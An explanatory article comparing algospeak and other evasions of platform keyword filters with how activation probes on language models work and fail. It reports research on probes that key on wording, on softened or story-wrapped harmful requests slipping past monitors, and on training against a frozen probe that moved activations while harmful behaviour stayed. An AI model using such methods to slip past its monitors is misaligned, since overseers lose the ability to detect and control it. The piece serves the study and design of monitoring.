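# Can a language model evade activation monitors the way users evade keyword moderation?

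## Keyword filters, activation monitors and three kinds of pressure

A keyword filter is a rule that blocks or flags text containing listed words or patterns. Online platforms have long used such filters to moderate posts, and people have changed their spelling to evade them. An activation monitor is a newer kind of detector that takes as input the numbers a language model computes while processing text, not only the text itself. Developers use it to detect things such as harmful requests and deception. The question of whether a model's internal numbers can escape detection by such a monitor, as a respelled word can escape a filter, is partly about wording and partly about how models learn.

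In 2012 Instagram stopped returning search results for a set of tags popular with people who promote eating disorders, including "thighgap". Users could still post "thighgap", but they switched to "thygap" and "thightgap" and stayed in touch, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). Algospeak is now the name for wording that people alter so that others understand it but automated moderation doesn't. It works because the filter and the reader process a word in unrelated ways. The filter compares its letters with a list that doesn't include "thygap", while a human reader sounds the word out.

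With a language model, the two processes are connected. To act on a respelled request, the model has to recover what the writer meant, and the monitor takes its input from that same computation. The equivalent of "thygap" would be a wording that the model can still act on but that produces activations the monitor does not flag. That is harder to achieve than staying off a keyword list, but not impossible, because the monitor uses only a small part of what the model computes.

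### From characters to a score

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each vector, using information from that vector and from those of earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama 2-7B, a small model common in this research, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

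Respelling a word changes its tokens, but the model's early layers then undo much of the change. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) misspelled words that Llama 2-7B stores as single tokens by swapping, deleting or inserting a character. At each layer, they checked which word in the model's vocabulary lay closest to the activation of the misspelled word's last token. The closest word was the original in about 40% of cases at the best layer, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer. When they split words into pieces without misspelling them, the best layer recovered more than 80%. The measure is strict, since an activation could carry much of a word's meaning without lying closest to that word.

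The repair can fail, depending on where the word is cut. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the repair in twelve models. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to the last one, and the next part of the layer combines that signal with the last piece. When "advanced" was cut into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same continuations as for the whole word. When it was cut into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word. So a respelled word sometimes turns back into the original inside the model and sometimes into something else, and the monitor receives the result.

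Most activation monitors are probes, small classifiers trained on activations. The simplest is the linear probe, which computes a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The product w·h means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results. If s exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, whose findings informed the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models, describe how to find the weights. One passes labelled prompts through the model, records the activations at a layer near the middle, and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones as well as they can.

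This example shows the arithmetic in two dimensions, with invented activations. Let w = (2, 1), b = −3 and the threshold be 0.

| Message | h | Score s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, plain words | (2, 1) | 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 | flagged |
| Same request, one word respelled | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 + 0.5 − 3 = 0.5 | flagged |
| Same request, softer words | (1, 0.5) | 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5 | missed |
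| Harmless request that sounds harmful | (1.5, 1) | 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 | flagged wrongly |
| Ordinary harmless request | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 + 0.5 − 3 = −1.5 | passed |

The probe's score changes only when the activation moves along one direction. Moving from (2, 1) to (3, −1) leaves the score at 2, while the much shorter move from (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) turns an alarm into a miss. In a real model, the activation can move in thousands of other directions without affecting the score.

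A message has many tokens, so the designer must also decide how to turn many activations into one verdict. Some probes use only the last token. Others average over the whole message, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the score of a long, otherwise harmless message. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a linear probe with averaging missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts. Using the single highest score can cause false alarms, because one unusual token can get the whole message flagged. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a system for blocking harmful model outputs, therefore smooth the scores over consecutive tokens.

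Probes are attractive because they cost less than using a second language model as a monitor, which can double the bill. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed, and it can finish before the first token of the reply, as *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) points out.

A keyword filter and an activation monitor therefore differ mostly in their input. The filter works on characters, and "shoot" is the same five characters in a photographer's email and in a threat. The monitor works on the activations the model computes from those characters in context, which can differ between the two messages. However, the probe may not use this difference well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that probes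 detect correlations. If most of the harmful examples in the training set contain certain words, weights that respond to those words will separate the examples very well. A lexical cue is a word, phrase or format that tends to accompany the property without being the property itself. A probe that has learned mainly lexical cues works much like a keyword filter.

Some monitors use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of a probe trained on labelled examples. An SAE is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features or latents, from a very large set. Researchers then try to work out what makes each feature active. A feature that is active on requests about weapons, for example, can serve as a detector for them. But often no feature or small group of features matches the concept a developer wants to detect.

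### Why false alarms decide the matter

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. In the table above, these rates are two in three and one in two. Every choice of threshold involves a tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false alarm here, but the detector then catches only one of the three harmful messages.

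The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has six pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, and the harmful message scores higher in four of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

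Because bad messages are usually rare, even a monitor with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 out of one million messages are bad, a 1% false positive rate produces 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 harmless messages. Even if the monitor catches all 100 bad messages, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to fall to 0.01%, which produces about 100 false alarms.

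*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in computer security. Its example is a small installation with 100,000 events a day and two real intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of the alarms would be genuine. With one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be, and the person on duty would soon stop checking them. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system much more than the detection rate does.

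AUROC does not reflect any of this because it does not depend on how rare the bad cases are. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect on detectors that look for signs of attack in an AI agent's tool-call records, where the arithmetic is the same as for activation monitors. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained attacks. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the proportion of correct alerts between 3.9% and 11.7%.

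This second effect can be severe for activation probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 29% to 42% on harmless prompts that sound harmful. It also reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, so a threshold set on easy traffic may work less well than a developer expects on other traffic. When choosing their threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

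A usable threshold has to be high, which makes evasion easier. A bad message that scores just above the threshold needs only a small drop in score to fall below it.

### Three sources of pressure

An activation depends on the text and on the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. A monitor's score can therefore fall because the text changed or because the model did. If the text changed, it matters whether someone was trying to lower the score.

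**Ordinary variation** involves no attempt to evade the monitor. People mistype and drop punctuation. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested a linear probe on Llama 3.1-8B that used the activation at the end of the user's message. Adding an average of 3.3 such slips to each test message lowered the true positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, with the false positive rate held at 1%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Among the 100 bad messages in the earlier example, 12 more would get through. David and colleagues note that someone could also make these typos on purpose, with little effort and no access to the model.

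A person can **search for a low-scoring wording** by hand, or a program can try thousands of variants. Researchers call the strength of this search optimization pressure. A paraphrase, which rewords a text but keeps its meaning, becomes adversarial when the writer chooses it to lower the score. Even a little pressure can be enough. Kramár and colleagues had one of Google's models hide each cyberattack request in a story, in a single attempt with no feedback, and checked automatically that the reply was harmful. Their selected probe missed 42% of these requests, compared with 9% of plain short ones.

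A model can understand a harmful request well enough to answer it and still represent it as fairly innocent, which leaves a probe for harmfulness little to detect. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested 647 harmful requests, each rewritten in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. The model answered 344 of them only when the wording was soft, and at a false positive rate of 1%, each monitor missed between 153 and 321 of those. Probes on the activations showed the same gap between refused and answered requests, only wider. The softer wording had changed the model's internal estimate of harm.

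**Training that changes the model** leaves the text unchanged. A developer can use the probe's score as a penalty, so that each training step adjusts the parameters to lower the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this with a penalty that reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. In the two-dimensional example, the harmful request at (2, 1) scores 2, and training could bring the penalty to zero by moving its activation to (0.5, 1). The penalty doesn't require the model to stop complying with the request. Roughly this happened when the researchers kept the probe frozen, meaning fixed while the model trained. The activations crossed the boundary, but the harmful behaviour remained. The researchers call this an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Harmful behaviour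 did fall when they kept updating the probes as the model changed.

An Instagram user who types "thygap" to get round a search ban knows that the ban exists and chooses the spelling deliberately. Training can produce the frozen-probe result without anything in the model representing the monitor. Each step makes small changes to the parameters that lower the penalty, and if moving an activation is an easier way to lower it than changing the behaviour, the activation moves. A model could in principle also represent the fact that it has a monitor and act on that, but a falling score is not evidence of this, because the score would fall in the same way without any intention. Better evidence would be a model whose activations shift when it has information about the monitor but not when it has none.

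## How users get past keyword moderation, and what it costs them

Blocking a word on a platform usually starts a cycle. Some users notice that the platform has deleted their posts or that the posts no longer turn up in searches, and they try another spelling, another word or a picture. Other users work out what these variants mean and copy some of them. Once a variant is common enough, the platform blocks it too, and the people who relied on it look for a new one.

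Instagram users who replaced "thighgap" with "thygap" kept changing their spellings. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that unusual spellings became more frequent in the community over time. According to Georgia Tech, posts under respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders. The ban therefore missed some of the posts that mattered most. This doesn't prove that the ban made anyone worse, because the people who respelled tags may have been the most committed to begin with. Stevie Chancellor, one of the researchers, suggested letting people search for the tags and showing them links to organisations that could help.

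Some of these spellings may have had little to do with the ban. Stewart and colleagues describe unusual spelling as one way a community builds solidarity and sets itself apart from outsiders. A variant can catch on because members like it, so the number of variants doesn't measure how often users tried to evade a filter.

The cycle has since spread beyond text. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how users now combine respelled words with images and sounds whose meaning only members of the community know. An innocent phrase or picture can also become a code after a cultural event, so moderators have to track new meanings of old words as well as new spellings.

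In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators who had used algospeak and had between 14,000 and 554,100 followers. Many had learned by trial and error what TikTok removed, comparing the videos that disappeared with the ones that stayed. They began by changing single words in captions and on-screen text, which they thought TikTok checked most closely. When a change stopped working, some went on to emojis, gestures or whispering. Several said that TikTok detected respelled words sooner than invented ones. Daniel Klug, who has studied algospeak on TikTok, likewise says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that the platform soon starts detecting a spelling such as "B00BS" and people move on to something else.

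The creators could see only what happened to their own videos. If a respelled video stayed up, they could not tell whether the original wording would have stayed up too. Their reports are good evidence of how people adapt, but weaker evidence of how well the adaptations work.

Many of these creators made videos about sex education, sexual assault awareness or LGBTQ+ life, and changed their words because they expected TikTok to remove harmless posts by mistake. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois, calls this "linguistic self-censorship" and argues that it affects already marginalised people most. Because of keyword filters, people who break no rule have to write in code to discuss their own subject, and some of the people they want to reach may not understand them.

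There is little data on how common the practice is. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos recommended to teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video apps. The researchers found coded terms in the text or speech of at least 11.05% of the videos and sorted the terms into 13 types. The true share may be higher, since annotators can count only the codes they recognise. Because the apps were already recommending these videos, the figure doesn't measure how many coded videos the apps had caught.

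### Kinds of disguise

Disguises differ in how much of the original word they keep. Misspelling a word keeps most of its letters. Symbol substitution, often called leetspeak, replaces letters with numbers or signs that look similar. Respelling a word by sound keeps the pronunciation but may change every written character. A code word keeps nothing of the original, and works only if the reader knows the code or can guess it from the rest of the message. A paraphrase also drops the original word, but needs no code because it says the same thing in ordinary words. People also use paraphrase to evade detectors of AI-written text.

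Leetspeak is older than social media. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato et al., 2023) reports one account of its origin, in which hackers used it to hide their pages from early keyword search engines. One obvious weakness of leetspeak is that a word full of odd symbols looks suspicious even to someone who can't read it.

Huertas-García and colleagues used this weakness to build a detector. They wrote a program that disguises words by swapping in similar-looking symbols, inserting punctuation or reordering parts of the word. They then used its output to train a language model to find disguised words in five languages. The model's F1 score was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the disguised words and most of what it flags is disguised. The researchers' own program generated the test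 examples, so the score may be lower on tricks that people invent later.

This approach works only when the disguise leaves a visible mark, which code words and paraphrases don't. In China, for example, "river crab" became a joke about censorship because it sounds nearly the same in Chinese as "harmonise", which is slang for censoring. The phrase contains no spelling error to detect, and a filter that blocks it will also block posts about actual river crabs.

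### What it costs to block every variant

Chinese has many homophones, so users can disguise a censored keyword by swapping in characters that sound alike. About 80% of Chinese syllables correspond to more than one character, and half of those correspond to five or more. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, wrote a program that does this for posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. For each character in a censored keyword, the program lists other characters with the same sound, ignoring tone. It combines them, ranks the combinations by how common their characters are and picks one of the top 20 at random. The random choice keeps the program from repeating one substitute, which a censor could add to the keyword list.

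The researchers then compared posts with and without homophones, which the TikTok creators could not do. They took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and posted each one twice from new accounts, once in its original wording and once with homophones. For 48 hours after posting, they checked every minute which were still up.

| | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posts sent | 608 | 608 |
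| Became visible to other accounts | 552 | 576 |
| Deleted while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
| No longer visible after 48 hours, for any reason | 226 | 239 |
| Average time before deletion | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

Posts with the homophones stayed up longer, but after two days Weibo had removed about 41% of the visible posts in each version. The extra hours can still matter to an activist, since other people may read and forward a post before it disappears.

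The threefold difference in time is based on only 31 originals and 177 disguised posts, because it covers just the posts that Weibo deleted from active accounts. Another 195 originals disappeared along with their accounts; Weibo blocked four of the 12 accounts and froze two. The experiment was also a weak test of a keyword filter, since Weibo refused only 17 of the 1,216 posts when they were submitted, seven of them originals. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that the censors paid less attention to new accounts without followers, and that many of the posts were about events that were no longer sensitive.

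The posts stayed readable. The researchers hired 22 native speakers through an online task marketplace, told them that homophones had replaced some words, and had three of them read each post. The readers reported difficulty in 52 of 1,824 readings, and 605 of the 608 posts were understood by most of their readers. But they guessed all the original keywords in only about 30% of the readings. The readers judged their own understanding, so some may have missed more than they realised. Still, it seems people can follow a message without recovering every disguised word.

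If the censor blocked all the homophones, it would also block many harmless posts. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues searched 11.7 million ordinary posts for homophones of 422 censored keywords and found an average of 5,510 matches per keyword. At Weibo's volume of about 100 million posts a day, that comes to roughly 47,000 harmless posts per keyword per day. The total for the whole list is nearly 20 million, or about a fifth of the daily volume, though this counts a post more than once if it matches several keywords. A person reading 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to check one day's matches for a single keyword.

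Evaders benefit from the problem of false alarms described in the previous section. A good disguise is something that innocent people also write, so the censor can find the disguised posts only by flagging a much larger number of innocent ones, which the censor is reluctant to do. The same problem arises for an activation monitor when a harmful request produces activations close to those of many harmless requests.

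### Evasion with instant feedback

Roblox, a gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children, checks each chat message before displaying it and replaces the parts it blocks with hash signs. Users therefore see at once whether disguised wording has worked, while users on Weibo and TikTok may wait hours to find out.

Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded the chat window on public servers of four popular games during 2024 and 2025. Software turned the video into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked some part of 88,273 of these messages, or about 4%. To see what people do after the filter stops them, the researchers read the chat histories of 94 users who each had at least seven masked messages. They stopped after 12,612 messages, when reading more users' histories no longer turned up new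 techniques.

The most common technique was to spread the message over several lines. After the filter masked part of one user's accusation, the user tried again with "CALLED ME", then "A", then a word that the filter masked, and finally an abbreviation of the insult, which the filter did not mask. No line contained enough for the filter to block, but anyone reading the chat could put the pieces together. Other users reordered the message instead of splitting it. After the filter masked a name at the end of "My name is also", one user moved the name to the front of the sentence and it went through.

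Users also altered spellings, replaced letters with symbols and used code words. The sixth technique was probing, in which a user tries several versions of a blocked word to find out what the filter allows. When the filter masked the name of another app, one user tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking and then described the name in parts. The filter's responses guided this trial and error, without the user learning or needing to know how the filter worked internally.

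Roblox's filter does more than match words against a list. Kaushik and colleagues point out that it sometimes masks a whole phrase, and Roblox's documentation describes a system that uses AI to judge context. Splitting a message still worked, probably because the system makes most of its decisions one message at a time. The researchers recommend judging whole stretches of conversation, but only for users whose messages the filter has often masked, because doing so for everyone would take too much computing power. A chatbot differs because its model normally has the earlier messages in its input, so the activations for the last piece of a split request can reflect the earlier pieces. Whether a monitor uses that information depends on its training and on which activations it takes as input.

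We can't estimate from this study how many Roblox users evade the filter, or how often they succeed, because the researchers selected people whom it had stopped repeatedly. The researchers also saw only the masked version of each message and had to infer the hidden words from what came next. Children make many spelling mistakes, so some of the "altered" spellings may have been ordinary errors that happened to get through.

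### The trade-off between detection and understanding

A writer who changes too little gets caught, and a writer who changes too much loses the reader. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turn this into a mathematical model. Let d be the amount of disguise, U(d) the share of readers who understand the message, and D(d) the probability that the detector flags it. They propose that understanding follows an S-shaped curve:

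U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here β is the amount of disguise at which half the readers still understand, and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. With little disguise almost everyone understands, and with a lot almost nobody does. Detection falls along a similar curve with its own midpoint and slope. The writer's best choice is the d that makes

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

as large as possible, since the message has to reach the reader and also escape the detector. If detection falls first, there is a range in which most readers understand and most messages escape. If understanding falls first, that range doesn't exist. A community that shares more background has a larger β and can use more disguise before its members lose the thread.

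To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose the six words in each that contributed most to its judgement that the sentence was misinformation. A researcher then disguised these words one after another, starting with the most important. The researcher applied seven strategies to each sentence at five levels, disguising about 10% to 50% of the words, which gave 700 items.

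Seven language models then did two separate tasks. In one, they judged whether each disguised sentence contained misinformation. In the other, they tried to reconstruct the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original. For GPT-4o-mini, a small model that the researchers analysed in most detail, the two curves crossed the halfway mark at these points:

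| Kind of disguise | Changed words before detection falls to half | Changed words before reconstruction falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Spelling changed to a known word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Sound-alike spelling | not within five levels | not within five levels |
| Spelling changed to an unknown word | not within five levels | not within five levels |

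The paper's appendix gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 for the detection of code words. With either figure, GPT-4o-mini became unable to recover the original words well before it stopped detecting the misinformation.

The model's formula implies that code words work poorly for the writer. After one code word, GPT-4o-mini reconstructed the original in 40% of cases, but the fitted curve implies that only about 7% of sentences escaped detection. If the two outcomes were independent, about 3% of sentences would have escaped and remained readable. After three code words, about 60% would have escaped, but the reconstruction curve is then close to zero, and no amount of disguise in between gives a good result. When spellings are changed to a known word, the same calculation gives about 24% after four changes, although the reconstruction curve fits those data only moderately well.

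Sound-alike spellings and spellings changed to unknown words failed for the opposite reason, because GPT-4o-mini could usually reconstruct them and still detected the misinformation. Fillies and colleagues explain that such spellings resemble ordinary mistakes or follow well-known rules, such as "@" for "a". This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a model's early layers often turn a misspelled word back into the original. A language model used as the detector can therefore undo many spelling tricks that would defeat a keyword filter.

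Reconstruction fell to half after 0.5 to 1.2 code words, depending on the model, and detection after 1.7 to 3.7. Reconstruction fell first in all seven models, but the gap was only about half a word for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emojis also impaired these two models less than most, both in reconstructing the words and in detecting the misinformation.

Reading and detection did not always decline together, however. With paraphrases, the small Llama and Mistral models failed to recover half the original words after less than one change, yet their detection never fell to half within the five levels. A model can flag a sentence as suspicious without identifying which words the writer replaced. Fillies and colleagues conclude that the two tasks rely on partly different signals.

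### What this means when the reader is a model

If a disguise defeats a chatbot's monitor by making the request unintelligible, the user gets a useless answer. The experiment suggests that this is the more likely outcome for code words, and it gives some support to the idea that a model is harder to evade than a word list. This support is indirect because the detector was a language model answering a question about the text, and the experiment did not measure activations.

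Strict reconstruction is also a poor measure of understanding, especially for paraphrase. A reader can understand a sentence containing "jab" without knowing that the word replaced "vaccine", yet this experiment counts a model that answers "shot" as wrong. So the figure of 0.76 for paraphrase mainly shows that synonyms are hard to reverse. The Weibo results support this, since readers reported no difficulty in about 97% of readings but recovered all the keywords in only 30%. The model also gave answers in the previous section's tests of softly worded harmful requests, which it could hardly have done without understanding what the user wanted.

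Replacing words can also change what a sentence claims. One of the researchers' examples starts as a false statement that masks deprive the brain of oxygen. At the highest level, emojis of unrelated things, including a bowl of ice cream, have replaced the mask and the oxygen. A detector that doesn't flag the result as misinformation may be right, since a reader without the key can't find the original claim in it. Detection may therefore fall partly because the sentence no longer conveys the claim, which makes it useless to someone trying to spread that claim.

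The lack of human participants matters most for code words. The researcher invented the substitutions for the experiment, and the models saw them without any surrounding conversation or community. Real algospeak spreads because people learn the codes by seeing them many times. Fillies and colleagues' theory predicts that shared background makes more disguise possible, but they did not vary how much background was shared. The data also cover only one subject, in English, and the 20 base sentences repeat familiar claims, which a model may reconstruct partly from memory.

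Fillies and colleagues conclude from the trade-off that a platform gains when it pushes harmful users away from paraphrase and towards stricter codes. The users then have to invent a code and teach it to their audience, and newcomers can't join in until they have learned it. This hinders someone who wants a large audience. It hinders a closed group less, and it hinders a person talking to a chatbot even less, because they need only one reader.

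### Four conditions for evasion

User evasion depends on feedback. Platforms often keep their moderation rules secret so that people can't adapt to them. The digital rights group EFF criticises this reasoning, which it sums up as "if I told you how it worked, it would stop working", and points out that creators lose income to unexplained decisions. The Roblox chats show that secrecy is a limited defence, because a user who sees the result of every attempt can make progress without knowing the rule. Similarly, a visible refusal or an interrupted answer gives the user information about an activation monitor, even if the developer never publishes the probe or its scores. A monitor that only alerts staff gives the user much less information, but it doesn't stop the answer in time.

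People also need a **motive** strong enough to keep them trying. The Instagram users wanted to stay in touch, the TikTok creators wanted an audience and, for some, an income, and activists on Weibo wanted to publish what the government had banned. Most users of most platforms find it easier to change the subject than to invent a new vocabulary. Kaushik and colleagues found that a small group of users sent most of the masked messages on Roblox. Moderators can similarly expect a few people to make many attempts at evasion.

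A disguise works only if the reader shares enough context with the writer to supply what was left out. Only three of the 608 Weibo posts confused two of their three readers. One was a reply shown without the post it answered. The other two discussed news that was nearly two years old and used homophones for all the important keywords. A language model may have learned popular codes from its training text. A user can also explain a private code at the start of a conversation, but the explanation becomes part of the model's input and can affect the activations that the monitor checks.

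Finally, evasion keeps working only if the **rule changes more slowly** than the users do. A Roblox user can produce a new variant in seconds, and the Weibo program produces one at random for every post. A platform has to notice a variant and decide whether blocking it will catch too many innocent people. A probe has weights and a threshold instead of a word list. These stay the same until a developer changes them, so a wording that gets past the probe once will usually do so again in the meantime, and the person who found it can share it.

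## Whether trained probes read words or meaning

A probe is easier to evade if it responds mostly to certain words or phrasings, because a user can drop those and keep the request. If it responds to the model's representation of the user's aim, the user has to change how the model represents the request, which may make the answer less useful.

During training, a probe can use any difference in wording or meaning to separate harmful examples from harmless ones, so it will usually learn some of both. A test on held-out examples from the same collection won't show this mixture, because the same words accompany the same labels there.

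### Two scores with the same AUROC

A small example from Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why accuracy can't settle the matter. Let T be 1 if a message has the property we want to detect and 0 if it doesn't. Let N be an irrelevant attribute that often accompanies T, which Klein calls a nuisance. One detector computes s₁ = T and another computes s₂ = T + aN, where a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, and a weapon word as the nuisance, the scores are:

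| Message | T | N | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a weapon word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Harmful, without one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, with a weapon word | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, without one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both detectors score every harmful message above every harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But deleting the weapon word from a harmful message lowers s₂ from 1.5 to 1 and doesn't change s₁. With a threshold between 0.5 and 1, s₂ still catches the message. But real scores are noisy, and a developer who wants few false alarms may raise the threshold to 1.2. s₂ then misses every harmful message without a weapon word.

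A detector that uses only the nuisance can still have a good AUROC. Suppose N matches T in 90% of harmful messages and 90% of harmless ones, and the detector's score is N. A random harmful message then outscores a random harmless one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they tie with probability 0.18. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.90, but on the messages where N and T disagree, the AUROC is 0.

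The simplest kind of probe shows how the nuisance gets into the weights. It takes as its weights the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. Suppose the model adds a direction u to the activation when T is 1 and a direction v when N is 1, with u and v of length one and perpendicular. If N matches T in a share ρ of the messages in each class, the weights come out as

w = u + (2ρ − 1)v

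With ρ = 0.9, this is u + 0.8v, and changing N alone moves the score 80% as far as changing T. With ρ = 0.5, N does not help predict T and gets no weight. Klein simulated such activations with added noise and several common training methods, and found that changing N moved the score about 75% as far as changing T at ρ = 0.9, and close to zero at ρ = 0.5. If u and v are not perpendicular, the score remains somewhat sensitive to N even at ρ = 0.5, because moving along v also moves partly along u.

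### Probes that failed on new datasets

Many published probes for harmful requests learned from one harmful dataset and one harmless one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, repeated this recipe on seven models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, using the activation of the prompt's last token in the last layer. On held-out examples from the same two datasets, accuracy exceeded 98%. They then tried the probes on datasets that had played no part in training. The results for the largest model in each family were:

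| Model and harmful training set | Harmless Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
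| Qwen2.5 72B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests, so the low figures in the last two columns mean the probe missed attacks. In several rows the probe flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, which is worse than flagging at random and can't be explained by a badly placed threshold.

A difference in format can explain these results. Alpaca, the harmless training set in all six rows, consists mostly of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe trained on this pair can reach nearly perfect accuracy by telling questions from instructions. Such a probe would classify AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless, because they contain mostly instructions, and would flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly. In the notation above, format was a nuisance with ρ close to 1. The experiment is strong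 evidence that this way of training a probe is unreliable. It is weaker evidence about probes trained on many sources with harmful and harmless text in the same formats.

Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes word-count classifier on the same datasets. It estimates how typical each word or short phrase is of each class and combines the estimates. Its accuracy on held-out examples ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, nearly matching the probes' accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes rely on similar surface patterns. But similar accuracy doesn't show that, because s₁ and s₂ are equally accurate and respond to different things. The comparison does show that vocabulary alone nearly separates these datasets, so high accuracy on them is no evidence that a probe detects anything more.

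To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in harmful requests while keeping the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the resulting harmless requests.

A keyword filter would have passed "How to make a bread" because the word "bomb" was gone. The probes were probably misled by the phrasing that remained. GPT-4o had been instructed to choose replacements that resembled the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and this may also have contributed. A language model often recovers the original of a misspelled word, as the first section described, so the model may still have represented some of the cleaned requests as harmful.

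When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned requests, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. This is consistent with the idea that phrasing had caused the false alarms. But these requests were harmless to begin with, so the result doesn't show that a harmful request would escape detection if paraphrased the same way. Paraphrasing might lower a harmful request's score enough for it to pass, or the harmful content might keep the score high. Only tests on paraphrased harmful requests can show which happens.

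Single words also affected the probes. The XSTest prompt set includes harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless prompts, the same kind of error that TikTok creators complain about in keyword filters.

Neither the layer nor the type of classifier made much difference. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, probes on the first, middle and last layers of three smaller models caught only 23% to 46% of AdvBench. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the same models whether a request was harmful, the models recognised 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests and almost never flagged a harmless one. The models could evidently make the distinction, but asking about harm also makes a model compute an answer, and its activations for the request alone may not contain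 that answer in a form a linear probe can use.

### Equally accurate probes with different weaknesses

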